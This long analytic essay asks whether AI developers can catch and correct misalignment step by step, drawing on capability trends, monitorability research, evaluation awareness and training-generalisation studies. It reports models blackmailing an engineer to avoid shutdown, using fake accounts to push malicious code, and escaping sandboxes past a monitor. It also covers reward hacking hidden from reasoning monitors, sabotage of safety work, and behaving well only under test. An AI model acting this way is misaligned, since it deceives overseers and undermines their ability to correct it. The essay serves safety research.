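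Kinniment and colleagues extended the measurements in November with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a new model can complete tasks about ten times as long as a model released a year earlier could. Although the trend is smooth, that is a large step for a company that updates its safety methods once a year.

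### Models above the trend in 2026

Epoch's line fits the year's record models closely. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, was the furthest above it, by 1.6 points, or about six weeks of progress. That was well inside the range Epoch would expect for a single new model. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the line in June. By mid-August no later model in Epoch's data had beaten its score, so if anything the record had fallen slightly behind the trend. The fit is close partly because Epoch drew the line through these same models.

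A larger surprise in METR's data is that Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached about five hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). With a doubling time of 129 days, the expected time horizon was about 7.4 hours, so Opus 4.6 was roughly 60% above trend. However, its plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR's tests could not settle whether it was on trend or far from it.

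Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative. Google DeepMind plans to prepare defences for the next few models, which is hard to do if a specialist's forecast for the year looks wrong within two months.

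The clearest candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but did not release to the public. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, Opus 4.6 is at about 153 and Mythos Preview, two months later, is at about 161. The earlier rate would have produced fewer than three points in that time, so Mythos Preview was about five points, or four months, ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its own chart in May, with the warning about horizons above 16 hours. METR's tests were becoming too easy to measure what may have been the largest step of the year.

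A model can also improve sharply at one skill while its average score barely changes. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9. But OpenAI calls Astra "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" and puts it in its Critical category for cybersecurity risk. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. The real gap may be wider, because 100% is the maximum score.

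Shah and colleagues' plan can withstand a leap like this only while other weaknesses limit what the model can do, and such limits become less likely as models improve. A leap in hacking ability matters less in a model that loses track of its work after ten minutes than in one that can finish a week-long project.

The pace also seems to have risen. As discussed earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the 1.4 estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low,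 which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the pace doubles and the company keeps releasing models at the same intervals, each step doubles in size. In the formula, the yearly risk then doubles at k = 1 and quadruples at k = 2. The company would have to check twice as often to keep its steps the same size, and repair faults twice as fast to benefit from the extra checks.

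In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded. Her extrapolation, which she calls naive, leads to superintelligence within a year. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is far too wide to support that as a forecast, but the extrapolation illustrates how progress could stay continuous and still leave developers with very few checks before the first critical try.

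### Many innovations, or several at once

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued at length in late 2021 about how gradual AI progress would be, and Cotra and several others joined in. Christiano expected transformative AI to come from a crowded field. He thought that when many people work on a valuable problem, most progress comes from small innovations, and that large jumps happen mainly in areas few people care about. Yudkowsky replied that the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew when earlier machines had not, and that nobody could have predicted this by studying trends in travel.

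Cotra replied that the first flight made little immediate difference to anything many people were trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. In Christiano's view, she said, AI had already had its first flight, and it had not been a huge deal at the time either. This is a good answer about economic effects, but it doesn't settle whether developers could correct a misaligned system in time, because the danger from such a system depends on what it can do when it first works, before anyone has built an industry around it.

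During the exchange, Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample in EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. The best estimate was that its predecessor would have needed four times as many. Christiano was unimpressed because he estimated that progress on the problem had been about fourfold and twofold in the two previous years, and that few people were working on it. He would have been much more troubled by a big commercial application based on a clever idea from a field with few researchers. Yudkowsky took this to mean that Christiano's view also allowed dangerous AI to come from a neglected field, which Christiano was betting against.

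Cotra proposed a bet on how many of a set of performance measures would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky hesitated because he expected both sides to claim the ordinary trend as a prediction of their own theory, and they never agreed on terms. Slightly less than three years later, three of the four measures Epoch studied broke upward. This would not have settled the bet, because Epoch studied trends over time, whereas Cotra had in mind trends in performance as models grew larger.

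Christiano can reasonably cite much of what happened next as support for his view. Thousands of people were working on language models by then, and after the break the record rose in small steps, close to a straight line. Even the break amounted to only months of progress. If progress toward dangerous AI continues as it has for the past two years, developers will have many chances to examine a model only slightly weaker than the one they are about to build.

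The reply is that one training run can combine several advances, which developers then release together in a single model. Epoch notes that over the same few months in 2024, developers used more computing power when models answered questions, relied more on reinforcement learning after initial training, and had models write out their reasoning. Each may have been a modest advance, but they reached users together. Similarly, Christiano himself called EfficientZero a grab bag of techniques, and said that combining two earlier methods would already have beaten the previous record by a good margin.

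Combining advances produces the same total rise in ability in fewer, larger steps. Suppose ten advances each add one unit of ability. If a laboratory introduces them one at a time, the two-fault risk in the earlier example is about 10%. If it puts five into each of two training runs, the risk is about 44%. The laboratory could avoid this increase by training and testing a model after each advance, but it would have to pay for eight more training runs and give a less careful competitor time to overtake it.

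## Whether failures show themselves in time

The third premise of the correction argument is that developers can observe a failure before it does irreversible harm. Small steps may keep failures mild, but a mild failure can still be hard to see. A failure is observable only if it leaves a trace in something developers collect, such as test results or logs. Developers also have to recognize the trace as a fault while they can still undo the damage.

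Developers can miss a failure because nobody knows what to look for, because the harm appears late, or because the system behaves well whenever people are watching. Only the third requires a capable AI. People missed faults for the first two reasons long before computers existed.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers the usual engineering method of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If this works for alignment, he thinks humanity probably survives, so the disasters mostly happen in worlds where it doesn't, and researchers should concentrate on those worlds. He names a sudden leap in capability and an AI deliberately deceiving its developers as two familiar reasons the method might fail. Most of his examples of failure involve neither, so gradual progress would not rule them out.

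His advice about priorities is less convincing than his examples. He treats each world as one where trial and error either works or fails, but fields vary in how quickly and clearly they provide feedback. Researchers can sometimes turn a problem they can't experiment on into one they can.

### Not knowing what to look for

Suppose someone asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The generator works, the owner publishes the plans, and the world gets clean power. But the design is also easy to turn into a bomb. Asking the model about this risk would have revealed it, but nobody asked. More testing of the generator would not have exposed the danger, because it doesn't appear while the generator is producing power.

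An AI could suggest better questions, but Wentworth doubts that people could always judge its advice. He imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder, which looks to the lord like an odd ritual involving dung, coal and brimstone. One AI tells him that the powder will explode, and another that the ritual lets his enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right, even if the AIs debate each other. He could make the powder himself, but he would be following instructions he doesn't understand from an AI he has no reason to trust. Hiring an expert has a similar drawback, since people who know little about a subject struggle to tell good experts from bad ones.

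Christiano is more optimistic about checking. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that verifying an idea is much easier than coming up with it in virtually every field of research and development. The lord, for example, could test the powder by burning a thimbleful from behind a wall. This is a fair answer to the gunpowder story, where somebody has already mentioned an explosion, but it is less help to the owner of the fusion generator, who never thought of a bomb.

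A recent example is chain-of-thought control, a model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. Developers rely on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so they would want to know how much of this ability a model has. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, observes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of it than any model current in October, but nobody knew this at its release because no benchmark for it existed yet. The correction loop did work eventually. Researchers thought of the question, built a test and ran it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by then the model was older and already in public use.

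Sometimes people can't say what success would look like. Wentworth quotes an earlier essay in which Christiano points out that trial and error can reveal how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether her victory would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime without preventing any crime, perhaps by discouraging complaints. Christiano expects people to notice such gaps and improve their measures for a while. But as the systems become more complex, he expects this work to become too difficult for human reasoning alone and to need its own trial and error, aimed at another easily measured goal. People might never all agree that things have gone wrong. This could happen without any jump in AI ability and with every model passing its tests.

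### Harm that appears late

Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. He argues that no laboratory test of the fuel could have exposed the harm, because it appeared only after decades of large-scale use. He accepts that anything deadly enough to cause extinction would probably be easier to notice. But lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and he suggests that such a slow harm could leave a society less able to deal with later problems.

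The history of leaded petrol only partly supports him. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public-health scientists warned about exhaust fumes soon afterwards. Companies went on selling the fuel for decades. It took a long time to measure the harm to the public, but people also ignored a warning they already had.

A fault that is slow to cause noticeable harm, like one that is slow to repair, can spread to later models before developers fix it. If the harm takes three years to become noticeable and a company releases a model every four months, nine successors may share the fault by then.

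Developers can also discover a failure months after it happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case in August, while gathering records to share with METR. That case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In the meantime, Anthropic had released the finished Opus 4.6 and announced several stronger models.

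Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the filter flagged, and found no other case as serious. This is good evidence that such incidents were rare. But the January incident had been on record for seven months before anyone at the company noticed it. The review also relied on Claude to recognize misbehaviour by other Claude models, so the reviewer and the models under review could share a blind spot.

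### Selecting for hidden faults

In Wentworth's simplest case, a software executive who dislikes the number of error messages on a dashboard pays programmers a bonus for changes that reduce the number and fines them for changes that increase it. The programmers soon write software that fails silently. The dashboard improves at once, but customers have the same problems as before, and later have more because nobody is finding the new ones.

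He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback works in the same way. In this widely used method, people judge a model's outputs, and training makes well-rated outputs more likely. This fixes some faults but also selects for those the judges overlook, even if the model isn't clever and doesn't intend anything. If judges consistently miss confident mistakes about medieval history, for instance, training will not remove those mistakes and may even reinforce them.

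Wentworth thinks one of the most likely failures is that a company will see early signs of misalignment and train the model until they disappear, without fixing the cause. One objection is that large organizations often hide problems from themselves, and humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that these problems often come to light only after a disaster, and that no twentieth-century disaster was big enough to kill everyone.

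Training can remove faults or hide them, so its overall effect depends on how often it does each. Suppose a company has 100 models, of which 60 are sound, 30 have open faults and 10 have hidden faults. Its test never fails a sound model, and it catches 90% of the open faults and 10% of the hidden ones. The company discards the models it catches with hidden faults. It gives those it catches with open faults one round of retraining, then tests them again. Retraining fixes half of them and leaves the other half with hidden faults.

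The test catches 27 of the models with open faults and one of those with hidden faults. On average, retraining the 27 makes 13.5 of them sound and leaves 13.5 with a hidden fault, and the second test catches 1.35 of those 13.5. About 98 models pass in the end. Roughly 25% of them have any fault, down from 40% originally, but the share with a hidden fault has risen from 10% to about 22%.

The outcome changes if the company discards every model it catches, or if retraining works better:

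| Treatment of caught open-fault models | Models that pass | Any fault | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 100 | 40% | 10% |
| Discard them | 72 | 17% | 12.5% |
| Retrain them, 50% become sound | 98 | 25% | 22% |
| Retrain them, 90% become sound | 99 | 15% | 12% |

Even discarding the models that fail the test slightly raises the share of remaining models with hidden faults, because the test mostly removes other kinds of models. Retraining leaves a smaller share than discarding only if it makes more than about 86% of the caught models sound. But a company that has spent heavily on a model will be reluctant to discard it. The company also can't easily measure how often retraining works, since repaired models and models with newly hidden faults both tend to pass the test.

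The company's own figures would greatly understate how many of its models have faults. At first, 28% of the models failed the test. If the company gave all the models that passed another, equally good test, only about 5% would fail, although about 25% would still have faults.

Whether the company has made itself safer depends on how much harm hidden faults do. If they do the same harm as open faults on average, the company is clearly safer. If a hidden fault does more than about 2.3 times as much harm, the final set of models is worse than the original one. A hidden fault might well do more harm than an open one, since developers will leave it uncorrected for longer. These numbers are invented, and the result depends most on the assumed 50% conversion to hidden faults. Several experiments have looked at how training can hide faults, but none measured that rate.

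### Penalizing what a model writes

In 2025, OpenAI researchers measured how much reading a model's written reasoning helps to catch it cheating on a programming task. The model cheated by ending the tests early so that its work appeared to pass. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), an automated monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of this cheating, while one that also read its reasoning caught 95%.

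The researchers also trained a different model with a penalty for reasoning that revealed cheating. The model cheated less, but it no longer mentioned the remaining cheating in its reasoning. Retraining does roughly the same in the example of 100 models, removing some of the misbehaviour and hiding the rest. The researchers urged developers not to penalize reasoning heavily.

Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report that Cheng quotes. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google looked for reward hacking, or earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. During training, features of the solutions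 associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, while words associated with it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the features of the solutions accurately reflect the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while those it did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that hacking fell by about a tenth, although the total rose by about a quarter.

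Google compared this with a similar run, made after the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google had not planned the comparison as an experiment, and one small run isn't enough to estimate how large the effect would be in a flagship model. But two companies have now seen the effect in different models, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

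A model's written reasoning may be incomplete even when nobody penalizes it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answer in their questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time on average. A monitor can therefore learn a lot when a model writes about cheating, but much less when the model doesn't mention it.

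Some evidence is reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported in March 2026 that leading reasoning models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. A model that can't keep a topic out of its reasoning will have difficulty hiding a plan from a monitor that reads that reasoning.

That limitation seems to be weakening. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, but had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. Models can also do more without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this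 way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes at most for earlier models.

The omission tests show only what models can do when instructed, and AISI gave no figures for how often they do it in ordinary use. Still, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the findings, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. That is a problem for the correction argument, which needs detection methods to keep working while developers learn from them.

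### Good behaviour in tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It does not spoil a test if the model would have behaved the same way without it. Similarly, a speed camera still gives an accurate reading of a driver who notices it but always keeps to the limit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency evaluation invariance. Developers usually measure awareness, but they need to know how much it changes the model's behaviour.

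In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organization that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, built simulated environments to test whether models would take covert actions. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that they found signs of such behaviour in leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained two OpenAI models to review a set of principles against deception before starting a task. *Deceptive Alignment*, a summary of research on the subject, reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The researchers could not rule out that the drop was partly due to the models recognizing the tests.

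Test recognition probably doesn't explain all of o3's improvement. Suppose the training only made o3 behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test, and the model still took covert actions 13% of the time otherwise. To bring the measured rate down to 0.4%, it would have to suspect a test about 97% of the time. That would have been a high rate for a 2025 model.

AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model that suspicious behaved perfectly in those cases and took covert actions in 13% of the rest, testers would see covert actions only about 0.5% of the time. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but a very low failure rate in tests is no longer enough to show that a model like it would behave well elsewhere.

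Anthropic's own figure for the same model is lower because it measures something different. Investigators used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting that influence a real choice. cheema reports that they found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

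A model may also behave worse when it believes that nothing is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

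The model's belief that it was in a simulation is therefore a poor excuse for its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since testers could otherwise explain away almost any failure.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether this is because training improved or because the models knew they were being tested. The forum writer mkatavic points out in *mkatavic's shortform* that the same two explanations are possible whenever alignment scores improve, and suggests writing unrelated new tests for each generation and running them on older models too. This would expose a model that had merely learned to pass the old tests, but not one that was good at recognizing tests in general.

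Monitoring models in real use partly avoids the problem of models recognizing safety tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and sends auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). But developers who rely on monitoring have to wait for a real failure, and a capable model may evade the monitor.

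AISI tested this by asking models to try to get out of a simulated sandbox while an automated monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. The 45% excludes the 64% of test runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, but easier ones got past it more often than before.

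### Studying deception in advance

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI ruin* that some alignment problems will not appear until AI is dangerous, such as a system changing its outward behaviour to look aligned. Christiano replied that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He accepted that if they don't solve it, they won't notice the other problems either. But he thought this made little difference to the overall odds, because unsolved deception would be fatal anyway, and once researchers had solved it, they could study the other problems.

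The reply is right that treating each problem that deception conceals as a separate reason for pessimism would count the same failure several times. It is less convincing as reassurance, because researchers would have to know that they had solved deception, and a method that failed by missing the best-hidden cases would look like a success. Solving deception also wouldn't help with cases like leaded petrol or the garage bomb, where nothing was trying to deceive anyone.

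Researchers' chance to study deception early may also depend on when it first appears. In *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* (2022), Adam Jermyn considers a world where sharp left turns happen near human-level ability quite dangerous, because researchers could not study deceptive alignment empirically there. They could if the first turn came in a weaker system. He suggests putting weak models into environments that encourage misalignment, so that the failures appear early. A commenter thought that researchers could safely study human-level AI as well, since it would probably be easy to contain in a properly constructed simulation. The accidental internet connections in Anthropic's tests suggest that such a simulation is harder to build than it sounds.

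In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Jermyn and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams identified it. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. Studies like this can help to estimate how often tests catch hidden faults, a rate that was made up in the example of 100 models. But the estimate may not hold for faults that arise naturally, because researchers can plant only the kinds of deception they have thought of.

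Developers might also detect a dangerous behaviour before a model ever displays it. In *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming* (2022), Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda discussed tasks on which language models' accuracy stayed low and then jumped as the models got larger, while the probability they assigned to the right answer rose smoothly. Perez and Nanda suggested that developers could measure the probability of behaviours such as power-seeking in the same way. If a model's probability of choosing a harmful action rose from one in a million to one in 100,000 and then to one in 10,000 over three generations, someone who tried each model a hundred times would almost certainly never see the action, but the trend would be clear from the probabilities.

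Small steps help here because a longer series of models gives developers more points from which to extrapolate. But developers still have to know which behaviour to measure. The probabilities could also mislead them if the model assigns a low probability to the harmful action only when it recognizes a test.

In October 2022, Jermyn took up that last problem in *Smoke without fire is scary*. He argued that if researchers see precursors of deception in a model, such as self-awareness and long-term planning, but suspiciously see no deception, they should treat its absence as evidence of deception.

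A perfect test record can be evidence that a model is deceptive if the model can recognize tests. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model is deceptive. A sound model has a 70% chance of a perfect record over a long series of tests, since sound models make mistakes too. A deceptive model that can't recognize tests has a 10% chance, so after a perfect record the researchers should lower their estimate from 20% to about 3%. But if the model can recognize tests, and a deceptive one would have a 95% chance of a perfect record, they should raise their estimate to about 25%.

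The conclusion depends on sound models making visible mistakes. If they always passed their tests, a perfect record could never be evidence against a model. It would be weak evidence in the model's favour if deceptive models nearly always passed too, lowering the estimated probability that the model is deceptive only from 20% to about 19%. Developers would need to know how often sound models make mistakes, which is harder to measure the more those models recognize tests and take extra care in them.

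## Whether corrections carry over to stronger models

Developers gain little by fixing a fault in one model if it returns in the next. A correction can fail when a model becomes more capable, takes on new kinds of tasks or is trained further. The fifth premise of the correction argument allows for such failures, since it requires only that corrections persist or that developers can renew them.

Suppose developers train a programming model not to delete tests that its code fails. If the correction persists, the model will still leave the tests alone after they make it a much better programmer. If the correction lapses, the better programmer starts deleting tests again, and the developers have to notice and retrain it.

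For most of a series of models, the argument requires only that developers can renew their corrections in each new model, because a lapse in a weak model does little harm. On the first critical try, when a system could take control irreversibly, developers can't wait for a lapse and then correct it. Their methods have to work the first time on a model stronger than any they have corrected before. Renewing corrections also requires that developers can still change the model. At present they can retrain a model whether or not it cooperates, but they could retrain a system capable of resisting only if it let them. Its willingness to accept correction would therefore have to persist for developers to renew any other correction.

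### Eight methods and eleven advances

In 2023, Pope listed eight techniques for aligning language models and eleven recent advances in capability, and said he didn't expect catastrophic interference between any pair. The techniques included reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers to fit written principles and then trains on the revisions. The advances included a better way of balancing a model's size against its training data, and a design called RETRO that lets a model look things up as it writes.

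Pope expects some interference. Switching to RETRO could change which settings work best for human feedback, and would give developers another component to analyse. But he thinks ordinary engineering can solve such problems, especially since the people behind the advances weren't trying to keep older alignment techniques working. He suggests checking this by picking an advance and an alignment technique at random from the two lists and measuring whether the advance makes the technique less effective.

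His claim is mostly about techniques, which developers would still have to apply to each new model. If he is right, correcting a new model usually takes little effort, because developers can reuse an existing technique instead of inventing one.

He makes an exception for techniques that depend on a network's internal structure. Different kinds of network need different interpretability tools, so developers might have to build new tools before they could examine a model with a new design. He is also less confident about AI systems that refine their own training data. He still thinks any particular batch of data is unlikely to break the alignment techniques, because current models learn from a wide variety of internet text without breaking them. This argument is weaker for data that a model has chosen for its own improvement, because that data could differ from internet text in some consistent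 way.

The lists give 88 pairs, but a new model may adopt many advances together, and eleven advances can be combined in 2,048 ways. Some combination could be harmful even if every pair is harmless. Most of Pope's eleven advances also make training cheaper or more stable. None gives a model tools or has it work alone for days, and such changes have since caused more trouble for alignment training than a new optimizer would.

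### Judging and doing

The AI researcher Beren Millidge goes further than Pope and argues, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), that an AI's grasp of what people want should hold up better in new situations than its skills do. Millidge began with a passing guess in a paper on reinforcement learning that a reward model, which scores outputs, usually generalizes better than the model that produces them.

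One reason is that judging seems easier than doing. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and recognizing a good outcome is easier than bringing it about. Reward models are often small additions to a much larger network, yet they work well. Children know what they want long before they are good at getting it. Language models learn a lot about human values from ordinary text, because people discuss them so often. A judge can also cautiously assume that anything unfamiliar is bad, whereas an agent that did so would achieve very little.

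In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes gives the example that he is firmly against making a super-plague, even though he has no idea how to make one. If developers can give an AI preferences like this, the preferences can cover actions that nobody yet knows how to carry out.

Millidge's evidence is mainly about understanding, which is a weakness because an AI could understand what people want without wanting to help them, as a fraudster may understand a victim. Byrnes says the optimists assume an AI has a robust motivation to be helpful or obedient, while the pessimists doubt that this motivation would survive a long series of discoveries. Millidge admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by trial and error.

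Millidge also warns that a reward model can have flaws that a stronger model will find if it optimizes directly against the scores. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a top score to one bad plan in a million. A model that considers ten plans per task will encounter such a plan about once in 100,000 tasks. A model that searches ten million plans per task will find about ten of them each time, and will probably choose one because they score so highly. The correction built on the reward model then stops working, even though the reward model is as accurate as before.

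*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* points out another asymmetry. A flawed training exercise still teaches ability, because a model may need to be clever and persistent to fool the checker on a hard mathematics problem. But if a model learns to fool the checker in an exercise meant to teach honesty, it learns the opposite of what the developers wanted.

Soares thinks a system able to reason well about its goals will drop restraints such as accepting shutdown. Byrnes summarizes a later version of the argument, from a discussion between Soares and Holden Karnofsky. In this version, an AI must think about its own thinking to make discoveries, which leads it to reconsider what it wants, and that causes trouble. Byrnes isn't sure whether to accept this and would first want to know how the AI learned to make discoveries. If Soares is right, evidence from models that can't yet reason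 this way is a poor guide to whether their restraints would last.

A much simpler example shows how a model's abilities can carry over to a new setting without its restraint. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests in English may comply with the same requests in Portuguese. It can do chemistry in both languages, but its refusals depend partly on the language of its training examples. Developers can look for such gaps by attacking a model in each language. *A Multilingual Red Teaming–Driven Safety Analysis of LLMs* (Pandeiro, Cabarrão and Moniz, 2026) tested five models this way in English and Portuguese. Once developers find a gap, they can add Portuguese examples to the training. This renewal is easy because everyone knows which languages exist. Developers would find it far harder to list all the new situations that a much more capable system might create for itself.

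### From chat to agents

Anthropic ran into a gap of this kind when its models began acting as agents. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes behaved terribly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat without tools, which had been enough for models used mostly for chat but not for agents.

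Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect that the model was falling back on what it had learned about AIs before its safety training, much of it from science fiction.

To fix the behaviour, the researchers first trained the model on thousands of dilemmas like the ones in the tests. Examples in which an AI resisted temptation reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also showed good reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. They then tried conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. These worked about as well as the larger set, with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

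The two kinds of training differed more in broader tests. Training on lookalike dilemmas improved scores on the original tests but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The model trained on advice did better in the audits too. So a developer who trains against the exact failure a test revealed may lose the ability to detect the wider problem without having fixed it. Kutasov and colleagues think training works best when it teaches a model the reasons for good behaviour as well as showing it examples.

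Small steps in capability would not have prevented the original gap, because a company could start using a model as an agent without making it any more capable, and its safety training would be just as incomplete. Fixing one agent failure also does not fix the rest. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud, among other failures.

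OpenAI researchers have found much wider transfer. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations and significantly worse on three. In a stricter test, where the conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on programming tasks.

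The main model refused more often, but this alone does not explain the gains. They also appeared on 14 of 16 evaluations based on real use, so the model probably had not just learned to recognize artificial tests. The experiment shows that good behaviour can spread from one subject to another, but both models were about equally capable, so it did not test whether good behaviour lasts through a large gain in capability. In a separate comparison of released models, openness to correction was still one of the weaker traits, and it is the one Soares most expects to fail.

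Bad behaviour can spread too. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about reward hacking, then trained it on tasks where it could cheat this way. At about the time it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety work. Ordinary safety training on chat then made it behave well in chat, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

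### What later training does to a correction

Developers often correct a model and then keep training it for other purposes. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that some corrections lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers made these corrections by training models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tried deliberately undoing a correction by training models to give bad medical advice. These are the falls in score, on scales from 0 to 1:

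| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |

The special training hardly protected the behaviour under attack, but it did a lot to stop the damage from spreading. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so a long course of ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

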